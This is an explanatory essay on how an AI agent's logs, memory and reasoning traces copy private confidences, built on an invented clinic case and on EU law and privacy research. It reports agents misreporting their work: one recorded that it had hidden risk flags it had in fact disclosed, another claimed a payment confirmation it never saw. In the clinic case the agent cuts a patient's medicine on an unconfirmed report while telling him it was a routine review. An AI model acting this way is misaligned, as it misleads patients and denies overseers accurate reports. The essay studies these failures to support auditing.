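# When the record of an AI's decision exposes people who confided in it

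## How a confidence ends up in the record of an AI's decision

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as email, databases or booking systems. Organisations that let agents make or prepare decisions about people need to check those decisions afterwards, so they keep a decision audit trail, a stored record from which someone can reconstruct what the system decided, on what information and why. Some of that information may come from a third person who expected it to be kept private. A complete audit trail then contains what that person confided, and often their name. Data protection law, medical records law, the rules of evidence and the design of the logs all affect who can read it.

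In this invented case, Anna and her brother Ben are patients of the same clinic, which uses an AI agent to chat with patients and manage repeat prescriptions. While moving an appointment, Anna tells the agent that Ben is selling his painkillers and asks it to keep her name out of it. At Ben's next renewal, the agent cuts the supply he receives each time from 28 days to 7. Ben, who may or may not have sold anything, asks the clinic why.

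### From message to backup

Anna's message first goes into the clinic's chat database, under her own account. The model behind the assistant needs the message as input to reply, so the chat log can hold a second copy.

Many agents also keep a long-term memory. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how such a memory grows. When a message arrives, the software looks up related memories and shows them to a language model with the message. The model then writes new memories, such as extracted facts or a summary of the session. The software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that a later search can find it. In one of the paper's tests, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 derived memories, and the smallest model used copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into memories it wrote. In Anna's case, suppose the model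 writes one fact (Anna reports that her brother Ben sells his painkillers and wants to stay anonymous) and one summary of the evening's chat.

When Ben's renewal comes up, the agent searches its memory for anything about Ben and finds the fact from Anna's chat. The clinic could hardly have warned her of this. An agent chooses when to search and what to search for, so, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which documents it will access.

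The model now writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action. Models often repeat private details there that they leave out of the answer. Here the model writes that the source is the patient's sister and that nobody has confirmed her report, and chooses a shorter supply as a precaution. It then sends the prescription system a tool call, an instruction containing Ben's patient number, the new quantity and a reason, "family report". The system stores that reason in Ben's file.

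How much of this reaches the log depends on a setting that the clinic may never have looked at. OpenAI's *Tracing*, which documents the company's agent logs, describes logging that is on by default and covers the inputs and outputs of each step. In its example, a single 97-second cycle of work left entries for 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The monitoring company Sentry also collects prompts, responses and tool results by default, according to its *Data Privacy* page. But under the open logging standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, developers should leave such content out unless the user opts in. If a clinic opts in, the standard's field for model input covers the chat history sent to the model, so a sentence that enters early in a run can recur in the entry for every later model call.

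Suppose the clinic logs everything and the agent makes two model calls after it finds the memory, one to decide and one to write to Ben.

| Step | What the clinic's systems now hold | Copies | Anna's name in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Entry in the chat database | 1 | Yes |
| Log of Anna's chat | Her message as model input | 1 | Yes |
| Memory | Extracted fact and session summary | 2 | Yes |
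| Search index | Embedding of each | 2 | Largely recoverable |
| Retrieval | Search result, repeated in the input of two model calls | 3 | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Log entry for the model's output | 1 | Yes |
| Tool call | Stated reason, in the log and in Ben's file | 2 | No, "family report" |
| Backup | Nightly copy of all of the above | 12 | As above |

That makes 24 copies, 20 of which contain her name or an embedding from which someone could probably recover it. This count is low because the last model call also receives the earlier tool call in its history, and a clinic usually keeps more than one backup.

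Meanwhile, the message Ben receives mentions only a change after a routine review, so the assistant has kept Anna's name out of the one place she would think to look. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, found in an audit of healthcare systems made of several cooperating agents. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its internal message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. In 1,000 test scenarios run after the audit, private details that the task did not require appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better, but systems of cooperating agents still have these internal channels. *AgentLeak* also notes that agents often disregard privacy instructions in their prompts when they coordinate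 with each other, and Anna's request to stay anonymous is such an instruction.

Deleting her original message would change little. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) reports tests in which an agent saw a made-up secret and built its memory before the source record was deleted. The exact secret could still be recovered from the summaries. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes how model providers' deletion functions also miss text that the model has rephrased or used in another session. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, a widely available memory program, and found that deleting a memory writes a copy of its old text into a history table.

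### The parties and what each wants from the record

Anna is the confider, the person who tells an AI system something expecting it not to be passed on. Ben is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The clinic is the operator, which runs the system and holds the records. Data protection law usually calls it the controller. An auditor is anyone inside or outside the clinic who checks the agent's decisions from its records, such as a pharmacist reviewing a sample of changed prescriptions or a regulator.

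A confider differs from someone a message only mentions. If Anna had added that Ben's flatmate buys some of the tablets, the log would also contain an accusation against the flatmate. But the flatmate told the clinic nothing, set no condition and probably does not know that the record exists. He has a claim to protection because the information is about him. Anna has that claim too, since the log shows what she did, and she has another because she set a condition when she spoke.

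If Ben learns that Anna reported him, she may face a family quarrel, or something worse if he is violent. She also has some interest in an accurate record. If she wrote that she suspected Ben, and the summary stated her suspicion as fact, she would want her original wording kept.

Ben's interest matters at least as much. He may be in pain, he must now collect his medicine four times as often, and he may have sold nothing. Anna could have misunderstood something she saw, or she could be lying because the two of them are fighting over money. To answer a false accusation, Ben needs to know which tablets he is said to have sold, when, and to whom. Sometimes he also needs to know who accused him, because an accuser's motive is evidence about whether the accusation is true. If he cannot answer it, it stays in the agent's memory and could come up again at his next renewal or when he asks for a referral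 to a pain specialist. Even if the accusation is true, he has an interest in knowing why his treatment changed and in keeping the story from people who have no part in his care.

The clinic has to prescribe safely and be able to defend the decision later, and it wants relatives to keep speaking up. It also has a less respectable interest in protecting a source, which gives it a convenient reason not to explain a weak decision.

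An auditor wants to find out whether the agent cut a patient's medicine because of one unconfirmed message, and whether it has done the same to others. The auditor rarely needs Anna's name for that, but does need her exact words and her relationship to Ben. The agent's own explanation cannot replace them. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), a policy brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, warns that the reasoning a model writes out does not always reflect how it reached its answer. An auditor who takes that warning seriously will ask for the agent's inputs, and the most important one here is Anna's message.

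### One person's data revealed through another's

Anna's message contains information about two people, and neither can control it alone. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives familiar examples. Anyone who uploads a contact list exposes everybody on it, and Cambridge Analytica collected data on the Facebook friends of people who had agreed to take a survey. The paper also repeats a distinction from earlier work between two sources of the problem. A single item can involve several people directly, as a group photo does, or people's characteristics can be linked, as they are between blood relatives. Anna's message is of the first kind. If she had added that addiction runs in the family, the clinic could also have drawn conclusions about her own health.

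When Anna reported Ben without his knowledge, his privacy depended on her. Once the agent has acted, her privacy depends on what the clinic gives Ben when he asks for his file. This is still true if the clinic removes her name, because only a few people could have made a "family report".

Hussain and colleagues separate the primary subject, the person an item mainly concerns, from secondary subjects, whose information the same item exposes. In the log of Ben's renewal, Ben is the primary subject and Anna a secondary one. In the chat log under Anna's account, a clerk who sorts by patient would probably treat Anna as primary and Ben as secondary. A clinic that searches only the requesting patient's file will therefore miss some copies, and others will also contain information about a second person. Language models often overlook secondary subjects too, so an operator that relies on one to redact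 a file may leave their information in it.

### Judging each reader of the log

Anna plainly wanted the clinic to have her message, so asking whether it was private or public does not help much. Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) instead ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which information moves. Nissenbaum's fuller statement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes any flow of information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the information passes, such as consent, "in confidence" or "required by law". A flow that departs from the settled norms of its setting counts as a violation on its face, as when a priest reveals a confession.

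Anna is the sender, and the clinic, as the provider of Ben's care, is the recipient. Anna gave the clinic two pieces of information, each with its own subject and type. One is about Ben, that he may be selling his medicine, and the other is about Anna, that she said so. Her condition covered only the information about herself, and she presumably hoped the clinic would act on the information about Ben.

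When the agent reads the message at Ben's renewal, the accusation stays within the clinic and still serves his care, so this flow of information is appropriate. The agent hardly needs Anna's name, because it could judge the report's reliability nearly as well knowing only that it came from a sibling.

An engineer who opens the log to fix a booking fault can see Anna's name, and so can a support worker at the company that hosts the log, though neither has any part in Ben's care. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this contextual migration, in which information moves from the setting where someone properly shared it into one with different norms. It can happen even when the user has switched the memory feature on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that access to information does not justify every later use of it. An agent may need a postal address to arrange a delivery, but has no reason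 to put it in a product-support request. The same argument applies even if the clinic counts its engineer as part of the clinic, so that the recipient has not changed. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a further parameter, and that she is coming to agree. For logs that stay inside one organisation, use would be the main parameter for judging whether information has been handled properly.

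An auditor's reading of the record is easier to defend, because medicine already accepts that someone bound by a duty of confidence will review prescribing. The auditor usually wouldn't need Anna's name. A judge who orders disclosure replaces the condition under which Anna shared the information with a legal requirement to disclose it.

If Ben read the record, he would learn both the accusation and her name. The accusation is about him, and patients ordinarily expect to hear why their treatment has changed, but he is the reader she most wanted to keep her name from.

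Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, but a departure from them does not settle the matter. She also weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Her medical example depends on the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and that of others. The same reasoning supports protecting Anna, since relatives who expect exposure will stop reporting. It also supports protecting Ben, because a patient whose medicine is reduced for reasons he cannot learn has cause to hide things from the clinic or leave it.

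Critics object that a test with so many parts can support almost any answer. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) notes that evaluating a new technology begins with finding an older setting that resembles it. Anna would compare the assistant to a doctor listening behind a closed door, while the clinic's lawyers might prefer a customer feedback form, which carries much weaker expectations of privacy. Diamantis predicts that in court the better-funded party's comparisons would tend to win. The prediction is about judges, and Diamantis allows that rival theories may be worse, but the worry is fair wherever the operator applies the test to its own logs. The five parameters are more reliable for describing what changes with each new reader than for deciding between Anna and Ben.

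Some evidence also suggests that people do not give all five equal weight. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their conversations with an outside body. Participants rated the sharing more favourably when the users had given informed consent, or when the conversations had been anonymised or stripped of identifying details. The purpose of the sharing made no detectable difference, and neither did whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company. These results support taking Anna's condition seriously, whoever is reading. But every recipient in the scenarios was an institution or a researcher, so the study did not test sharing a conversation with the person it was about, such as the brother.

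## Choosing what to record

Default settings and ordinary software made 24 copies of what Anna said without anyone at the clinic deciding to, and the clinic now has to decide how much of this to keep. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies that make or use certain AI systems to keep logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from holding more personal data than they need.

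### The logging duties in the AI Act

The Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The clinic's agent would probably be high-risk only if it is a medical device or part of one. Software that changes prescriptions on its own might well meet that condition.

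*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It ties these events to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system), and monitoring by the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider chooses which events to log.

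Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. A clinic that buys its agent is a deployer, and one that builds its own is also a provider. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that if the agent runs across several outside services, there may be no single company that holds the whole record.

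None of these logging duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market by its date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

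The Act does not mention reasoning text. Mahale searched its documentation and record-keeping rules for high-risk systems and found neither "reasoning" nor "agent". Article 12 refers to "events", and a provider could log as an event that a model reasoned for eight seconds without storing any of the text. The purposes of record-keeping in Recital 71, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), are tracing systems, checking that they comply and monitoring them in use, all of which concern the system as a whole. Mahale concludes that the Act leaves the level of detail to the provider and neither requires nor prohibits a record of why a system reached a particular decision.

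Technical standards may settle more of this. When the European Commission requested a logging standard, it told the standards bodies only to cover everything in Article 12, which Mahale calls circular. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on levels of traceability, retention and privacy. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) notes that neither the draft nor the matching international standard was final in June. An operator designing a log now should leave room to change the format.

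Some authors think a thin log would still fall short. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but points to Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand and override a high-risk system. If nobody can tell from a record why the system decided as it did, the record is poor evidence that anyone could have overseen the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the stronger claim that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient even for Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many failures begin in how they delegate to and supervise each other. The clinic could partly answer both arguments by recording whether a pharmacist saw the change to Ben's prescription before it took effect, and what the pharmacist's screen showed. An auditor could learn a good deal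 from this, and it need not reveal anything more about Anna.

### The limits in data protection law

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR limit a log. Under data minimisation, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Under storage limitation, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Both already apply, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. A European clinic can therefore break the law by recording too much about Anna, while the AI Act does not yet require it to log anything. A later section covers the separate requirements of medical records law.

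Minimisation can favour a longer record, because the data must also be adequate. If the clinic kept only the words "family report" and Ben disputed the cut, nobody could establish whether Anna had seen him sell tablets or had guessed. One copy of her message would settle that. The clinic would struggle to name a purpose for keeping the copies repeated in the input of each model call, since they would add nothing.

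The six-month minimum seems to conflict with storage limitation. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen treats the minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. But according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, it does not apply where other law provides otherwise, "in particular" the law on personal data. The clinic can avoid most of the conflict by choosing what to log, since the Act sets how long logs must be kept but largely leaves their content open. If the log contains Anna's message, the clinic must either keep the message for six months or argue that the exception applies. If the log contains only an event and a pointer to the message in a separate store, the message can have its own retention period. A regulator might still treat the separate store as part of the log if the agent writes to it automatically, so the clinic should document what each store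 is for.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a catalogue of compliance checks, similarly calls for retention and deletion policies that keep only necessary records, and cites the same two GDPR principles. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this is less of a problem because the documentation describes the system in general and need not mention Anna or Ben.

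### Four levels of record

An operator can choose among four levels of detail, each of which includes the ones before it.

**Event data** covers what happened and when. For Ben's renewal, it would include the time, the agent's version and permissions, the tool it called, the change from 28 days to 7, and the fact that no pharmacist approved it, but nothing Anna said.

**A structured reason with a pointer to evidence** adds a few fixed fields. Here they might state that the reason was suspected resale, the source was a relative, nobody had confirmed the report, and the original message is at a given address in a restricted store. American credit law already requires something similar. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) explains that a lender's records must let someone reconstruct the principal reasons for a decision in a form that can be given to the customer.

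**Full inputs and outputs** add everything the model read and sent, including Anna's words as stored in the agent's memory and the message to Ben. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports a record on roughly this scale, arguing that an audit trail has to reconstruct a whole chain of decisions and actions because agents call tools and hand work to other agents.

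**The full reasoning trace** adds what the model wrote to itself on the way.

The table shows how far each level would let an auditor answer four questions about Ben's renewal.

| Question | Event data | Structured reason and pointer | Full inputs and outputs | Reasoning trace as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have authority to cut the supply? | Yes, from its permissions and any approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
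| Was the evidence adequate? | No | Partly: it was one unconfirmed report from a relative | Yes: the auditor can read the report and everything else the model saw | Yes, with the model's own account of how it weighed the report |
| Did it rely on a forbidden ground, such as Ben's ethnicity? | Only as a pattern across many patients | Only if the agent gave that ground as its reason | Partly: the auditor can see whether the model had the information, but not whether it used it | Sometimes, if the model wrote the ground down |
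| Did it mislead anyone? | Only about its actions, such as an approval that nobody gave | Partly, if the auditor also gets the message sent to Ben | Yes: the model read an accusation and told Ben about a routine review | Yes, and perhaps whether it meant to hide the reason |

Event data can be more useful than it might seem. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions of a coding agent on one developer's computer to find out how often it edited code and then handed back control without checking its work. They wrote rules to classify what the agent did after its last edit, then tested the rules on random samples, looking only at tool names and shortened commands. After correcting for errors, they estimated that 23.4% of the episodes ended without a check. A clinic could use a similar method to learn how often its agent changes a prescription before a pharmacist has looked at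 it.

The weakness of the structured reason is that the model supplies it, whereas the software itself can record which memory the agent retrieved. A model that explains itself poorly in a long trace will not do better in a short field. Khan and Kumar K S treat whatever an agent reports as a claim until separate evidence supports it, and the clinic should label the field as a claim too.

The pointer also needs something to point to. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed summary of a piece of agent work that gives the location and hash of each session log behind it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, so anyone who later opens the log can tell whether it has changed. The signature proves who produced the summary and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is complete or true. Kainan and Hershman work for a software company, wrote with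 programming in mind and do not report that the design has been used. They want the log to be as complete as possible, including the reasoning, so their design would leave the clinic holding just as much about Anna, though the clinic could keep the summary readily available and restrict access to the log.

Linking the logs matters more when several agents share a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that no single log then captures the complete decision. If one agent at the clinic chats with patients and another manages prescriptions, both should record the same case number. Otherwise, an auditor who finds the cut in the prescription log will be unable to trace its cause in the chat log.

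Full inputs also let an auditor rerun the decision, which is the most direct way to look for a forbidden ground. Mahale shows how easily a rerun can mislead. The demonstration uses an artificial chain of four steps, in which the outcome depends only on a retrieval and a later action. Deleting a step would put the system in a situation it would not normally encounter, so Mahale redraws the step at random and compares the new outcome with the original. If every later step is also redrawn, a useless step before the retrieval appears to matter exactly as much as the retrieval, because the retrieval is redrawn too. If the later steps' random choices are held fixed, the useless steps show no effect. But in about one run in ten the retrieval shows no effect either, because its direct influence and its influence through the later action cancel out.

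A clinic that wants to run such tests would therefore have to store both the model's inputs and the random values behind its choices. Even then, if Ben's supply still fell to seven days in one rerun, that would not prove that Anna's report had made no difference. Mahale has worked this out on paper and in simulation but has not tried it on a working agent.

### What a reasoning trace is worth to an auditor

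In Ben's case, only the trace contains the model's full reason, which was that a shorter supply was a precaution after an unconfirmed report. An auditor who reads it can ask whether this kind of precaution is allowed at all.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea in which an agent sent a new employee a welcome email saying the staff handbook was attached. The tool call contained no attachment. Two steps earlier, the agent had noted in its reasoning that it could not read the file and would not be able to attach it. Without the reasoning trace, a reviewer could see the mistake but not that the agent had the correct information when it wrote the email.

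There is also some evidence that models' answers depend partly on what they write in a trace. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) replaced private details in models' reasoning with placeholders after the models had written it, and they then did their tasks less well.

But a trace can also be false. In another of Baek and colleagues' tasks, a customer asked for a refund, and internal risk flags required a supervisor to decide. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the flags. It then listed them in its reply to the customer, and afterwards recorded that it had told the customer "without revealing internal risk flags". An auditor who relied on the agent's own account would have cleared it. A different agent, booking a flight, claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared on the page, then created two calendar entries for the unconfirmed flights.

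These misstatements concern actions, so a reader can catch them by comparing the trace with the messages and tool calls. Berrick warns of a model that omits its real reason, which is much harder to catch because no tool call contains the reason. If the trace gives Ben's ethnicity as a reason for the cut, an auditor therefore has strong grounds to investigate, but a trace that never mentions it is only weak evidence that ethnicity played no part. In that case the auditor still needs the inputs and a comparison with other patients.

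### What traces and transcripts contain

For *Leaky Thoughts*, Green and colleagues tested 13 models as personal assistants. They invented eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and 20 people, each with 26 details such as name, age and health conditions. In each prompt, they asked whether the assistant should share one of the details. They told the models to use placeholders for private data when reasoning. Of the eight reasoning models whose traces the paper analyses on this point, seven used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and the other did so in 5%. Real private details appeared in 19% to 78% of each model's traces, and in close to half for six of the eight models.

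Much of this comes from simple recall. When a prompt asks about someone's age, the model writes the age down before considering whether to share it. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (mostly words or parts of words) instead of 175, the share of reasoning traces that used private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while the answers became about 10 points more private. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

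In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 11 types of personal data, with 100 trials per type. Each prompt included the data and a policy against repeating it. On average, the data reappeared in 52.3% of trials when the models answered directly and in 86.3% when they reasoned step by step. These figures overstate how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the prompts asked for the data outright. The differences between types of data are more useful. Card numbers and social security numbers appeared least often. With step-by-step reasoning, five of the six models repeated the person's name in every trial, and the sixth did so in 84 of 100. If the same holds at the clinic, the detail Anna most wanted to protect, a name, is among those a model is most likely to write down.

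Both studies used invented people. Khan and Kumar K S searched real working transcripts, recorded between April and October 2026, for strings that look like passwords or access keys. They found them in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records, spread across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of the 1,326 were prompts that a person had typed, while 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were instructions it sent to tools. Some matches may be false alarms, but the most reliable ones were 208 appearances of five access tokens, or about 40 each. The sample is one developer's work and concerns credentials, which are easier to search for than confidences. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect an agent that repeats a password whenever it needs one to treat the name of Ben's sister differently.

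Khan and Kumar K S also logged the same sessions without the text of prompts, messages, commands and results. This log contained none of these strings and took up a fifth of the space. With a log like this, an auditor of Ben's case would have had only the event data column of the table.

The Singapore and Korea test measured what agents disclosed while they worked, not what their logs held. It showed that a correct result is little evidence that an agent handled data safely. Three unnamed models performed 12 routine tasks ten times each in two separately built test environments. Between 15% and 58% of runs met every criterion for both correctness and safety, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment. In one task, a customer asked about a late delivery and pressed for the supplier's identity and prices. In Singapore's environment, two of the models met every correctness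 criterion in that task but failed at least one safety criterion in every run. Baek and colleagues found such failures by having another model examine the whole transcript, including the reasoning and tool calls, and by reading a tenth of the transcripts themselves. They would have missed many of these failures if the records had been less detailed.

### Keeping private details out of the trace

If instructions to use placeholders fail, an operator can try to change the model's behaviour more directly. Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) do this in *SALT* by adjusting the numbers inside a model while it runs, without retraining it. They collect prompts for which the model's reasoning leaked private data and prompts for which it did not. For each prompt they record the model's internal state at the last token of the input, a long list of numbers written here as *h*. They average the states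 for each group, subtract the non-leaking average from the leaking one and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, *s*, that points towards leaking. When the model handles a new prompt, the software replaces *h* in the final layer with *h* + λ*s*, with λ chosen to push the model away from leaking.

On 2,912 test prompts, the share of traces that leaked fell from 72.7% to 59.5% for the largest of three models. For a mid-sized model it fell from 38.5% to 31.6%, and its answers became about 6% less useful. The smallest model went from 7.7% to 5.3%, but its answers were so poor that the result means little. An operator could not promise Anna anything on this basis, since the largest model still leaked in more than half its traces.

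A better version of the method could create a different problem by hiding the reason for a decision. Batra and colleagues aim to keep private details out of the reasoning without changing the final answer. That does no harm when the detail is irrelevant, like a diner's age in a restaurant booking. But Anna's report is the reason for the decision about Ben. If steering kept it out of the trace and the agent still cut the supply to seven days, the trace would omit what an auditor most needs to find. Training could have the same effect, because a model rewarded for leaving private details out of its traces might learn to use them without writing them down. Batra and colleagues measured leaks and the quality of answers, but they did not test whether a reader could still tell from a steered trace why the model answered as it did. An operator should want that result before using such a method on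 decisions about people.

The objection applies much less to hiding a name than to hiding the reason for a decision. The clinic could have the software replace "Anna" with "a sibling" before the model reads the memory. The model would then have no name to repeat but could still write openly about an unconfirmed report from a sibling. Batra and colleagues describe an earlier system, PAPILLON, that works on this principle. A local model rewrites the user's text before sending it to an outside model, which cut leaks of personal data to 7.5% and kept the quality of responses at 85.5%. Ben may still recognize Anna from "a sibling", but an engineer or an outside auditor would not learn who she is.

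### A default for the clinic

The clinic can keep event data for every run with little risk to anyone's privacy. It should also record a structured reason for each decision that affects a patient's care, with the model's claims marked as claims. In countries under the AI Act, users of Annex III systems such as credit scoring have a practical motive to do this now. Mahale notes that affected people have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, well before any duty to keep the logs that could support one.

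Full inputs and outputs are worth keeping when the agent reduces or refuses something, because the patient may challenge the decision and the evidence behind it. One restricted copy is enough, with names replaced where the decision did not depend on them. For harmless runs, such as moving an appointment, the clinic can switch off content logging.

Reasoning traces are the hardest records to justify keeping for long, because they contain a lot of private data and are only moderately reliable evidence. The clinic can collect them freely while it tests the agent on invented patients, and those tests are where it is most likely to discover that the agent acts on unconfirmed accusations. In live use, it could keep the traces of adverse decisions for as long as patients usually take to complain, and delete the rest within days. Some complaints will arrive late. Ben might notice the change only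 at his second or third collection, and if the trace has been deleted by then, the auditor will have to work from Anna's message, the agent's other inputs and what the agent told Ben.

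## What to tell the person confiding, and whether to use what they say

Anna knew nothing about logs or retention periods when she asked the clinic's assistant to keep her name out of it. She probably assumed the assistant could agree to this.

### What people expect and what providers do

In surveys, people doubt that chatbots are private, and many confide in them anyway. Tran and colleagues asked their 300 ChatGPT users to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that their chats would stay private, and the average was 40. About 82% called such conversations sensitive, yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health advice and 27% for mental health support.

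Interviews suggest some reasons people confide in chatbots. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), LGBTQ+ participants said a chatbot felt more private than a person and would not judge them. Some confided in one before coming out publicly, and they are among those with the most to lose if the conversation gets out. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe it cared about them, but they disclosed more because it seemed to understand their situation. Reminding Anna that she is talking to a machine may therefore do little to make her careful.

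People also misjudge their legal protection. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Seven believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected their chats, although it does not apply to most chatbot companies. Seventeen had only a vague idea of what happened to their data, and 13 never read privacy policies. A clinic does owe Anna confidentiality as a patient, so she may wrongly assume that what she tells its assistant about Ben gets the same protection as her blood tests.

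These samples are small. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) notes that no large representative study has measured what users think happens to their chats. The nearest evidence it cites is a Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 US adults, 45% of whom said chatbot companies should never store health information.

Christakis also compared what five consumer services told their users in February 2026.

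| Service | Use of chats for training | How long copies may last |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default. Rating a reply can override an opt-out for that conversation | About 30 days for temporary chats. No separate period given for chats that staff review |
| Gemini | On by default while the user's activity setting is on | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes the original |
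| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | 30 days, or up to 5 years if the user allows training and does not delete the chat. Up to 2 years for chats flagged as unsafe |
| Grok | On by default. Rating a reply can override an opt-out for that conversation | About 30 days for private chats. No separate period given for chats that staff review |
| DeepSeek | Allowed by the policy, with an unclear default | Not clearly stated for chats that staff review |

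All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google tells users plainly not to enter confidential information. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* reports that six US developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all trained on chats by default, and that some kept them indefinitely.

Both comparisons cover what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Christakis also leaves out business contracts and healthcare systems, so the table does not describe Anna's clinic. The clinic has to check its own supplier's contract for the same points, because it needs to know who can read Anna's message, and for how long, to give her an accurate notice.

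### Whether an assistant's promise binds the clinic

If the assistant had replied, "Of course, this stays between us," the clinic could be responsible for that promise even though nobody there had approved it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

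In an older American case, *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), reporters promised a political consultant anonymity, but their editors overruled them and printed his name. The US Supreme Court held that freedom of the press did not prevent him from suing, and he eventually kept an award of $200,000. English law can impose a duty of confidence even without a promise, if a reasonable person receiving the information would have realised it was confidential.

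None of this settles how a court would treat an AI system's promise of secrecy, and a small-claims ruling like *Moffatt* binds no other court. But an operator would be unwise to assume that the promise has no legal effect. The promise also may not protect Anna, because a private assurance cannot cancel a court order or Ben's legal rights over his own data. The clinic could be liable to Anna for breaking a promise that the law did not allow it to keep. In the US, a promise of confidentiality can also affect what a clinic may withhold from a patient, which a later section covers.

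The clinic should therefore not let the model discuss confidentiality. When someone asks for secrecy, the software can show a fixed text that the clinic has written and checked, and the log can record which version the person saw. Instructing the model never to promise confidentiality is a weaker safeguard, because the model's wording varies from one chat to the next.

### A notice that Anna could understand

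When an organisation collects personal data from the person they concern, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell that person who it is, why it wants the data, its legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them and what rights the person has. Anna probably received a general privacy notice when she registered as a patient, and the clinic need not repeat what she already knows. But that notice is unlikely to have told her that a remark about her brother could change his prescription, or that he might learn she made it. If the clinic collected her message in order to move an appointment, Article 13 requires it to tell her about the new purpose before using the message for Ben's care.

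A short notice could link to the full legal details:

> **Before you tell us about someone else**
>
> You are writing to an AI system run by the clinic. We keep your message for 12 months, and the pharmacist and our privacy officer can see your name. If you send us a concern about another patient, a pharmacist will read it and may look into it. It could affect that patient's care. We will not volunteer your name to the patient, but we cannot promise that they will never learn it. They may guess, or the law may require us to tell them. You can phone the pharmacist instead and ask what would happen before you say who you are worried about.

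Every sentence in the notice has to be true of the clinic's systems. If the hosting company's support staff can open the log, the notice must mention them. The 12-month limit must also apply to backups, or the notice must say separately how long they are kept.

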